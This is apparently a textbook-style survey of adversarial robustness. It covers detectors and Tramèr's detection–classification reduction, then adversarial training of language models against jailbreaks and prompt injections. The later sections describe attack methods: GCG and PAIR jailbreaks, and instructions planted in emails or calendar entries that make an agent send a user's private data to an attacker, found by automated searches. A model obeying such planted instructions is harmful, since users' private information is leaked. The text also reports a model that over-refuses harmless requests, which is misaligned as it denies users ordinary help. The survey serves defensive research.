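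### Detectors retrained on informed attacks

The obvious way to make a detector robust is to train it adversarially. Metzen and colleagues tried this in 2017, and Lapid, Dubin and Sipper returned to it in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024). Their method, RADAR, trains a separate detector network on the images, using one of the attacks from the 2021 retest.

The researchers tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Before the retraining, the detectors recognised ordinary PGD attacks almost perfectly, but informed attacks evaded them 84% to 99% of the time on average, at a 5% false positive rate. After the retraining, no detector let through more than 6% of informed attacks, and most let through none.

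These results are far better than those for Metzen and colleagues' hardened detector. This may be partly because the budget was sixteen times as large, and larger changes are generally easier to detect. When Lapid and colleagues tried other budgets, up to 17% of attacks succeeded. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would choose smaller changes.

Lapid and colleagues ran all the tests themselves. They used two informed attacks, the one used in training and a similar one from the same 2021 paper. Each step could move a pixel by nearly half the budget, so the search was rather coarse. After the retraining, the attack stopped making progress within a few steps, which they took as a sign of robustness. Gradient masking can have the same effect, and all of their attacks rely on gradients. In a convincing test, outsiders would design a new attack for the finished detector and also try a search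 that doesn't use gradients.

Lapid and colleagues also say their approach involves no trade-off with clean accuracy, but they overlook the ordinary images that the detector wrongly rejects.

Newer work has not changed the general assessment. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a cycle in which researchers propose defences and informed attackers break them, and it states that no current defence is satisfactory for deployed systems that handle both images and text. Its evidence on detectors, however, is the 2017 study of ten methods, so it is little help in judging whether retraining of the kind used in RADAR would survive an outside test.

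## Whether detecting is easier than classifying

Researchers turned to detectors partly because detecting an altered image seemed easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr proved that the two tasks are closely related. Anyone with a detector that is robust at distance ε can construct a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, though the classifier may be far too slow to run.

In the theorem, "detector" means the whole system, including the classifier. Tramèr counts the system as robust on an input if it labels the original correctly and doesn't give a wrong label to any version within distance ε.

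### From a detector to a classifier

The new classifier handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If the detector refuses, search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that point's label.
3. If there is no such point, return a label at random.

Suppose the detector is robust on a clean input x, and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The search always finds an accepted point, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. If the search finds a different accepted point x′, then x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x by the triangle inequality, and every accepted point that close to x has the correct label. The classifier therefore answers correctly in either case.

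The classifier's clean accuracy is also at least as high as the detector's. The classifier outputs the detector's label whenever the detector accepts the input, so it is right on every clean input that the detector labels correctly, and it may also correctly label a few that the detector rejects. For example, a detector with 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 yields a classifier with at least 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy at 4/255.

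Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

### From a classifier to a detector

The converse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector. The detector runs the classifier on its input, then searches within ε/2 of that input for a point with a different label. If it finds one, it rejects the input. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

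Suppose the classifier is robust on x, whose correct label is "dog". All points within ε/2 of x then get the label "dog", so the detector accepts x and labels it correctly. Now suppose an attacker finds a point x̂ within ε of x that the detector accepts as "cat". All points within ε/2 of x̂ must then get the label "cat". But the midpoint between x and x̂ lies within ε/2 of both, and the classifier cannot give it both labels, so no such x̂ exists.

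Clean accuracy suffers more when a detector is built from a classifier than in the reverse construction. The detector refuses a clean input whenever the classifier assigns a different label to some point within ε/2 of it, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. For example, if a classifier has 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy at 4/255, the resulting detector answers only 60% of clean inputs correctly.

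### An example on a line

Suppose inputs are numbers, and the only clean ones are 0, which belongs to class A, and 10, which belongs to class B. A classifier that assigns each input the class of the nearest clean one switches from A to B at 5, so it is correct under any shift below 5. A detector that accepts only 0 and 10 can't be fooled by any shift below 10, because it rejects every other input. Neither limit can be improved, since a shift of 5 can move both clean inputs to the same point, and a shift of 10 can turn one into the other.

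With ε = 9, if an attacker moves 0 to 4, the detector refuses the input and the search covers −0.5 to 8.5. The only accepted point in that range is 0, so the new classifier returns A. In the other direction, with the same ε, the detector built from the nearest-point classifier refuses everything within 4.5 of the boundary, from about 0.5 to 9.5. Moving 0 by up to 9 therefore never produces a B.

Tramèr states both theorems for any measure of distance, but the proof of the converse needs a midpoint between two inputs. Images have one under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances if colour values can be fractions, but counts of keywords in a file may not. If class A is at 0, class B is at 5 and only whole numbers are possible, the nearest-point classifier is robust at 2.5, since the only possible shifts within that distance are 1 and 2, and neither changes its answer. No detector can be robust at 5, because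 a shift of 5 turns A into B.

### Which limits carry over

A proof that no classifier can be robust on some task also limits detectors, provided that the proof holds for classifiers of any speed. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy when the attacker can change each feature by 0.06. By the reduction, a detector with the same clean accuracy can do no better at 0.12. (Tramèr's text halves the budget at this point instead of doubling it, which appears to be a slip.)

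In that task, refusing inputs does not help even at 0.06, because an attacked input looks just like a rare clean one, and a detector with high clean accuracy has to answer most rare clean inputs.

Proofs that robust classifiers are hard to compute do not show that robust detectors are. A fast detector would imply only that a slow robust classifier exists, which is consistent with those proofs.

### What published detectors implied

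The reduction offers a quick check on new detectors. If a paper's results imply a classifier far better than any known, either they amount to an unreported breakthrough in classification or they are wrong. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than the best available.

Most of the papers did not report robust accuracy with abstention, so he estimated it from

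robust error ≤ false positive rate + share of attacks missed + clean error.

One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly flagged at most 20% of ordinary images by mistake, missed at most 19% of attacks at an ℓ2 budget of 4, and had a clean error of 5%. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%, which implies that a classifier with 56% robust accuracy exists at a budget of 2, where the best known classifier had 10%. The same method was also claimed to be robust on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, which exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

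The table shows five more cases. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's inner features lie from those typical of each class.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label (Grosse) | MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
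| Principal components (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | ImageNet, ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| The Odds are Odd | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Classifiers have improved since this comparison, so some of the narrower gaps may have closed. The Mahalanobis claim implies 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, which would still be a record. The best networks of 2024 reach about 75% at 8/255, which is easier because the perturbations are smaller.

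Most of the 14 papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and Carlini and Wagner had already broken several of the detectors. The check would have given reason to doubt the papers' claims without a new attack, but passing it does not show that a detector is robust. The Odds are Odd passes the check, yet an attack designed with knowledge of its detector evaded that detector completely.

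Results for systems with proven robustness closely match the theorem. One classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr takes these two pairs of results as further evidence that a detector can handle about twice the budget of an equally good classifier. Two pairs are limited evidence, however, and he cautions that the reduction means less for proven robustness, because unlimited computation would make such proofs much easier.

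A factor of two in the budget still makes a large difference to robust accuracy. The best classifier in his comparison had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, so the converse allows a detector with about 79% at 8/255. The best 2021 classifier in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison reached only 66% at 8/255, even with 100 million extra images. So even if detection is "nearly as hard" as classification, being able to refuse inputs could raise robust accuracy by more than ten points.

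### What the theorem leaves open

The search makes the constructed classifier impractical. In a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 4/255 lets each of the 3,072 colour values take up to nine whole-number levels, which makes about 10²⁹³¹ possible images. A gradient-based search would be faster, but it could miss the accepted points, so the guarantee would no longer hold. Tramèr considers an efficient reduction implausible, at least by this method. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier matches it.

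Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising, because the reduction builds a classifier from it without extra training data. For systems that may refuse to answer, *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) defines the amount of data required as the smallest number of examples that reliably brings some learning method close to the best achievable robust error. Tramèr thinks robust classifiers lack data rather than computing power, since adversarial training can already produce classifiers that label every attacked training image correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues have since shown that more computation during training helps, but the classifier built by the reduction uses its extra computation only when it answers. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether extra computation at that stage could make a classifier more robust.

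Real attackers and defenders both have limited computing power. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) compares a defender who publishes a classifier and flags suspicious inputs with one who also computes a new answer for each input. In classification, a defender can turn the second kind of defence into the first with little extra computation. A secret coin toss during training determines whether the system flags the inputs the second defender would flag, or every input on which the second defender's answer differs from the published classifier's. Two different labels cannot both be right, so a difference means at least one is wrong. The resulting system is only half as good at telling attacks from ordinary inputs.

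The paper proves a gap between the two defenders for generative tasks, where two different answers can both be right, but shows that classification has no such gap. It converts a defender that answers into one that flags, so it doesn't provide the fast conversion from detector to classifier that Tramèr's theorem lacks.

Both of Tramèr's proofs also require a true distance, which must satisfy the triangle inequality. An adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, can change its pixels by any amount but must cover one small connected area. If one patch alters the top left corner of a picture and a second alters the bottom right, each change is small, but no single small patch covers both. This violates the triangle inequality, so the proofs don't apply to patches.

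Some theory places no limit on how much an attacker can change an input. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes Rejectron, an algorithm that receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs. An attacker may have replaced the test inputs with anything. Rejectron fits a classifier h to the training data, then looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible. It refuses to classify the inputs on which the two disagree, then repeats the search on the rest.

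For example, suppose h splits a line at 5, and the training examples are all below 2 or above 8. A split at 3 fits them equally well but gives a different answer for a test input at 4, so Rejectron refuses that input. The method needs the test inputs in advance. It could also refuse far too many inputs with large neural networks, which can fit the same training data in many ways.

### Training for low confidence

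If detection and classification are closely related, a single network might learn both. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) train a classifier to be less confident the further an altered image is from the original. The system rejects any image whose highest label probability is below a threshold.

Ordinary adversarial training demands a confident, correct answer everywhere within the budget. Stutz and colleagues suspected that networks cannot sensibly extend this confidence to larger or different changes, whereas low confidence is safe to extend in all directions. Their method, CCAT, trains on equal numbers of clean and altered images. For an altered image with change δ, the target probabilities are a mixture of the correct label, with weight λ, and an equal probability for every label, with weight 1 − λ, where

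λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)¹⁰.

With ten labels, the target for the correct label is 1 for a clean image, 0.41 for an image changed by a tenth of the budget, and 0.10, the same as guessing, for an image changed by the full budget. The attack used in training searches for the image that gives the model the highest confidence in any wrong label, since that image is the most likely to pass the threshold.

The table gives error rates among images that pass the threshold. The threshold rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. The adversarially trained network also trained on half clean and half altered images, and it could reject images in the same way. The altered images used to train both networks all had ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03.

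| Dataset | Training | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ∞, 0.06 | ℓ2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Adversarial | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% |
| SVHN | CCAT | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% |

CCAT did much better against ℓ2 attacks, which neither network had been trained on. It also lost little accuracy on clean images. With no inputs refused, its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% after adversarial training and 8.3% after ordinary training.

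One result suggested that the attacks missed some adversarial inputs. On SVHN, the best single attack on CCAT gave an error rate of 23.6%, but combining all attacks and restarts raised it to 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the best single attack came within four percentage points of the combined result. Stutz and colleagues concluded that CCAT was harder to attack, but misleading gradients would produce the same pattern.

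Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) retested CCAT four years later in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. They trained networks by the original procedure and attacked them by maximising the confidence in each wrong label, with several step sizes. On SVHN at 16/255, robust accuracy with abstention was 62.3% against the main attack from the original paper and 9.1% against the new one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it fell from 43.7% to 27.7%, and the lower figure is fairly close to what the full set of original attacks had already found. The retest covered only ℓ∞ attacks, so it does not settle whether the ℓ2 results would hold.

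### Two measures of confidence

Confidence, the highest probability that the network gives to any label, is unreliable on its own under attack, so *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pairs it with "true confidence", the probability given to the correct label. When confidence is above one half, true confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. It is above one half for a right answer, because the two measures are then equal, and below one half for a wrong answer, because the wrong label has more than half of the probability.

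The correct label is unknown when the system is in use, so Pang and colleagues train a small extra network to estimate true confidence, the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The extra network shares most of its layers with the classifier and outputs a factor A between 0 and 1. The estimate is the classifier's confidence in its top label multiplied by A. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.2 for a picture of a dog, the ideal A is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

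The factor can be slightly wrong and still separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it is always within 0.1 of the ideal, and the classifier's confidence is 0.6. For a right answer, the ideal factor is 1, so the estimate is at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. For a wrong answer, true confidence is at most 0.4, so the estimate is at most 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.46, and a threshold of one half still separates the two cases.

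The guarantee therefore depends on the factor staying accurate on attacked images, and an informed attacker can target the factor too. Pang and colleagues answer Tramèr's theorem by estimating how hard the factor is to learn. They compare learning it to within 0.05 to sorting images into 20 classes, which they place between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in difficulty. They expect this to work for 70% to 90% of unattacked test images. For attacked images, they refer to the accuracy of classifiers with proven robustness, which is far lower.

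The measured gains were small. With thresholds that refused at most 5% of correctly classified images, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 57.3% of the attacked images it accepted using plain confidence, and 58.2% using the new estimate. In a similar test, knowing the actual true confidence would have raised accuracy from 57% to 89%, so the extra network captured very little of the possible benefit. These attacks targeted only the classifier.

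Pang and colleagues also ran informed attacks and report that their method still did better than the alternatives. In one of these tests, the attacker's image had to score above the median of the training images, a threshold that would reject about half of them. A realistic threshold would be easier to pass, so the changes the attacker had to make in that test overstate the protection.

### When refusing has a cost

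Chen and colleagues object that Tramèr's counting rule does not penalise a system for refusing inputs with even the slightest change, which an attacker can exploit. If a car's system refuses a speed-limit sign because of a few faint marks, a person may have to take over. On MNIST, a change of 0.02 or less was enough to make CCAT refuse 99.3% of the test digits.

They therefore make the penalty for a refusal depend on the size r of the change. One version of the penalty is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ. With t = 2, the penalty for refusing a clean image equals the penalty for an error. It falls to a quarter of that for an image changed by half the budget ε, and to zero for one changed by the full budget.

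Their method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), is a practical form of Tramèr's converse. For each input, it runs ten steps of PGD within a small radius to try to change an adversarially trained classifier's prediction, and it rejects the input if the label changes. The radius on CIFAR-10 was about 1.4/255, much less than the 4/255 that the converse would use for a budget of 8/255. With a larger radius, the system would catch more attacks but also reject more clean and slightly altered images.

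Chen and colleagues proved how the radius affects this balance when there are two labels. Suppose the budget is 8, the radius is 2 and a correctly classified image is more than 6 away from the boundary. After a change of up to 4, the image is still more than 2 from the boundary, so the system answers correctly. A change of up to 8 may move it across the boundary, but by less than 2, so the system refuses it. If refusing altered images carries no penalty, the best radius in this theorem is half the budget, which gives Tramèr's result. The proof assumes a perfect search within the radius, but PGD only approximates one.

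The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results. Clean accuracy counts refusals as errors, so it is the share of images accepted multiplied by the accuracy on those images. Robust accuracy follows Tramèr's rule.

| Training | Reason for refusing | Clean accuracy | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Never refuses | 84.8% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial | Low confidence | 78.8% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
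| CCAT | Low confidence | 84.7% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Pang's method | Low estimate of true confidence | 78.6% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial | CPR | 80.5% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES | CPR | 78.0% | 57.1% | 21.9% |

In this retest, Pang's method was no better at 8/255 than a simple confidence threshold, and CCAT did worse than a network that never refuses. CPR raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by about nine points and lowered its clean accuracy by about four. CPR also passes Tramèr's check easily, since its 57% at 8/255 implies a classifier with only 57% at 4/255, well below the 79% that classifiers had already reached.

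CPR rarely refused inputs with small changes. Even if every refusal counted as an error, its robust accuracy at 8/255 would be about 44%, compared with 47.6% for the same network without CPR. CPR had the lowest total loss in every comparison except MNIST with t = 2 at the budget used in training, where the classifier could have classified many of the altered digits that CPR refused.

Chen and colleagues designed the attacks on their own method, but they made a serious attempt to break it. Their strongest attack searched for images that get the same wrong label before and after the consistency check. It ran the real check forwards and used a simple approximation for the gradient, a technique that Athalye and colleagues had used against defences that block gradients. Robust accuracy was 60.7% under AutoAttack, 57.4% under this attack and 56.7% under the full set of attacks. The tests used only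 1,000 images, so differences of one or two points between methods may be due to chance. CPR also makes every prediction slower, because each image needs ten forward and backward passes in addition to two ordinary predictions.

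## Adversarial training of language models

Unlike image classifiers, which pick a label from a fixed list, language models write their own answers, so attackers try to elicit harmful answers and actions rather than wrong labels.

- A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse, such as help with a crime.
- A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model reads while working for somebody else, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the model obeys it.

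*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls the planted instruction an indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks direct prompt injections. "Prompt injection" on its own usually means the indirect kind. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections both fit the usual definition of an adversarial input, because they change the input without changing the correct response. A model should refuse a forbidden request however the user words it. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the model should still provide one, whatever instructions the email contains.

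### What changes with text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can't change a token by a small amount. The gradient can suggest promising replacements, but the attacker has to run the model to find out whether they work. An attacker who may add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possibilities.

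Text also has no agreed measure of distance. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Researchers therefore usually specify which kinds of change the attacker may make, rather than limiting the size of the change with a single number like ε.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful answer or action. A person or another model has to judge whether an answer is harmful, which introduces errors. Prompt injections are often easier to score, because a program can check whether the model carried out the planted instruction.

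Three methods from 2024 kept the min-max structure of adversarial training for language models. One ran the inner search for damaging inputs over the prompt itself, one over the token embeddings, and one over the network's internal activations. Their experiments used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

### Searching for prompts during training

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 510 harmful requests for testing models and a training method called R2D2. The method uses GCG, an automated search that edits a prompt to make a chosen harmful answer more likely. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one full search took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre chip. At that rate, the 4,000 searches in the training run would have taken over 1,300 hours.

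R2D2 saves time by improving a pool of 180 prompts gradually:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and run five steps of the search on each, against the current model.
2. Update the model's weights to reduce the loss on these prompts.
3. Keep the altered prompts in the pool for later rounds, but reset a fifth of the pool after every 50 updates.

For an attacked prompt x, a harmful answer t and a standard refusal r, the loss is

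−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x) + J_chat.

The first term makes the harmful answer less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely. J_chat is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which discourages the model from refusing everything. The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight chips.

GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. This difference does not measure the effect of the training, because the two models differ in other ways. Zephyr 7B is a better comparison because it has the same base model as the R2D2 model and similar chat training. The R2D2 model was more robust than Zephyr against every attack tested, but the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG. Averaged over all attacks, Llama 2 7B Chat was more robust than the R2D2 model.

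*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests, including "Tell me a story". The harmful training prompts were mostly commands, and the model had learned to refuse sentences in that style. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier concluded that training preserved general performance, after the model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 6.5 for a comparable model.

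Widely used knowledge tests did not reveal the problem because they leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as part of a conversation. The safety tests included the template, so the model could do well on each kind of test without being both useful and safe in either mode.

### Perturbing word embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the slow search through tokens by attacking embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts each token. These numbers can change by any amount, so the attack can adjust them with gradient steps. It takes ten steps to find a small change δ to a harmful prompt's embeddings that makes the harmful answer more likely. They cap the ℓ2 size of the change to each token's embedding at a value between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's size.

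Their method CAT trains the model by minimising

−log p(r | x + δ) + log p(t | x + δ) + J_chat.

The middle term has no lower limit. It is −4.6 when the harmful answer has a probability of 1% and −9.2 at 0.01%, so training could keep lowering it while everything else got worse. CAT therefore greatly weakens the term once it falls below a cut-off. R2D2's version, −log(1 − p), levels off by itself, but Xhonneux and colleagues could not find a setting for it that made the model robust and kept the model useful.

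A second method, CAPO, does without the harmless conversations by comparing the model with its original version, p₀:

h = log[p(r | x + δ) / p₀(r | x)] − log[p(t | x + δ) / p₀(t | x)].

Training minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a constant and h measures how much more the trained model favours the refusal over the harmful answer than the original model does. Suppose the original model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.1, while the trained model under attack gives them 0.4 and 0.05. Then h is log(0.4/0.2) − log(0.05/0.1) = 1.39. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2 and the loss is 0.38. Because the target is fixed, moving ever further from the original model does not keep lowering the loss. A smaller β raises the target, which makes the model more robust but less useful.

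Finding one altered input takes 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that the saving over a whole training run is at least 299-fold. However, they count 2,000 updates for R2D2. Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would reduce the saving to about 75-fold.

The protection largely carried over to real prompts, which matters because nobody can type an altered embedding. PAIR, an attack that uses prompts written in ordinary language, succeeded 10% of the time against a Zephyr model trained with CAT and 40% of the time against the R2D2 model. Two other models trained with CAT, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, remained vulnerable to PAIR. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack tried, but the test used only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate could still be as high as 7%.

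Fine-tuning with CAPO gave no protection without the embedding attacks. A single gradient step worked about as well as ten but reduced usefulness slightly more. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, so the correlation is weaker evidence than 0.99 suggests.

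Models trained with CAT and CAPO refused far fewer harmless requests than the R2D2 model did, even when those requests were phrased like harmful ones. The CAT and CAPO models' scores on general tests still fell somewhat. Larger budgets made the models more robust but less useful, and at the extreme the model resisted attacks but could do nothing else.

### Perturbing inner activations

In latent adversarial training, the attack changes the network's internal activations instead of its input. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) chose this approach because the activations represent more abstract features than the input does. They hoped it would remove harmful abilities that ordinary fine-tuning tends only to suppress.

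If f is the part of the network before the attacked layer and g is the part after it, the basic method minimises

J(g(f(x) + δ), r),

where δ is the change within the budget that minimises J(g(f(x) + δ), t). The attacker steers the model towards the harmful answer t, and the defender trains it to give the refusal r anyway. In practice, the attack used PGD on four layers spread through the network and changed only the values belonging to the prompt.

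The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B. Refusal training uses no attacks and teaches the model to prefer refusals over harmful answers. The last column shows results when attacks on both the embeddings and the inner layers are added to this training. The first five rows give the success rates of published jailbreak methods.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
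|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone accounts for much of the improvement, except against PAIR, where it made the model more vulnerable. The table also cannot show how much the latent attacks contributed, because no Llama 3 model was trained with embedding attacks alone. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks the judging model counted as successful had failed.

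They also trained Llama 2 7B with several methods. The original model answered 97.6% of harmless requests, the version trained with R2D2 answered 93.8%, and the one trained with embedding and latent attacks answered 96.2%. R2D2's severe refusal problem may therefore have been partly specific to the model that Xhonneux and colleagues tested. Latent training used over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer chip-hours, which are the more practical measure of compute.

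Later research mostly built on the embedding approach. *MixAT* (2025) adds some attacks on real tokens to embedding training. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this improves performance at a similar running time. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why changes to embeddings, which no user could make, prepare a model for jailbreaks written in ordinary text.

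### Training Gemini against prompt injections

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini, a commercial model, to resist prompt injections. Gemini can call tools that read a user's email or calendar, and the text those tools return may contain an attacker's instruction. The model does not reliably separate instructions it should trust from data it should only read. Getting better at following instructions can make it easier to attack.

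In each test, the conversation contains a private fact, such as a passport number, and the user asks for a summary of an email or a calendar event. The attacker's instruction, x_adv, is hidden in the retrieved text. The attack succeeds only if the model calls a tool that sends the correct private fact to the attacker. Since the attacker does not know the fact or the conversation in advance, one instruction has to work in many conversations. The attacker therefore tries to maximise

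E[A(M(x_user, d_priv, x_adv), d_priv)],

where M is the model's response, x_user is the user's request, d_priv is the private fact, and A is 1 if the response leaks the fact in the required form and 0 if it does not. The researchers searched for instructions on one set of fictional conversations and measured success on 500 others.

The attacks came from three automated searches. TAP and Actor-Critic produce ordinary language, while Beam Search produces partly random text. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of the three succeeded in more than 70% of conversations in every scenario. Finding a highly successful instruction cost under $10.

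### Defences outside the model

Before retraining the model, Shi and colleagues tested eight defences that left its weights unchanged. Some reworded or marked the retrieved text, and others used a separate check to flag attacks. They tested each defence against instructions from the three searches, run once on the undefended model and once with the defence in place. In 16 of the 24 comparisons, the attack adapted to the defence did at least as well as the unadapted one.

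In the other eight, adapting the attack made it less successful. That should not happen with a perfect search, because an informed attacker can always reuse the old instruction. Shi and colleagues suspect that an effect like gradient masking is the cause.

One of the strongest defences was a simple warning to the model, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information. It cut TAP's success rate to 10.8% in the calendar scenario, even when the search took the warning into account. But such a warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

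### How the training worked

The researchers used the attacks and the warning to build training data for Gemini 2.5:

1. Generate varied conversations involving many tools and kinds of private information.
2. Insert instructions that made the model disobey the user. The three searches supplied the first examples, and a language model expanded them into many thousands.
3. Add the warning to produce safe responses to the same conversations. Keep only responses that ignore the planted instruction and complete the user's task.
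4. Fine-tune the model on the conversations and safe responses, and combine this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good behaviour.

The desired response here is to complete the task rather than refuse it. The model also writes this response itself, so training on it should disturb the model's other behaviour less than training on a standard answer written by someone else. To test whether the protection generalised, the researchers included the email tools in the training data but not the calendar tools.

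The table gives the success rates of the best instruction each search found. The attackers searched against each model directly, with no outside defences.

| Scenario | Search | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
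| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues describe this as an average reduction of about 47%, meaning percentage points. The best available attack matters more to a user than the average, and the best attack's success rate roughly halved in the email scenario but barely changed in the calendar scenario. TAP also needed no more queries than before to find its best instruction.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably made the natural-language attacks harder to resist. If so, the training achieved more than the table shows, but confirming this would require testing a version of Gemini 2.5 without adversarial training.

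### Old attacks and new ones

Gemini 2.5 appeared much more robust when tested with old attacks. Shi and colleagues used 1,799 prompts containing instructions developed against Gemini 2.0 and involving five tools absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that without further testing they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

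The adapted tests used the same three searches that helped generate the training data, so an unfamiliar kind of attack could succeed more often. They also covered only text and a single harmful tool call.

Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 lowered TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. The rate on Gemini 2.0 with the warning was 10.8%, so most of the protection in this scenario came from the warning, and the new model added a little. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning may be overfitted to their simple tests.

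They also dispute the view that adversarial training always makes a model less useful. They cite Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 1392 on the public leaderboard LMArena, matching other top models at its launch. This shows that a model with this training can be competitive, but the many other improvements since Gemini 2.0 could easily mask a small loss in usefulness.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in earlier tests of defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they attacked 12 published defences, including adversarially trained models and detectors, and adapted their attacks to each. Their success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

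### Training and test results since late 2025

Developers have since made the attacker a continuing part of training. In December 2025, OpenAI released "a newly adversarially trained model" for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, after its own tests uncovered a new class of prompt injections. CyberScoop reports that the company built an automated attacker from language models and improved it with reinforcement learning. In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI says it continuously trains new agents against this attacker, concentrating on attacks that still work. This is closer to the original min-max idea than training on a fixed collection of old attacks. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI nevertheless called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

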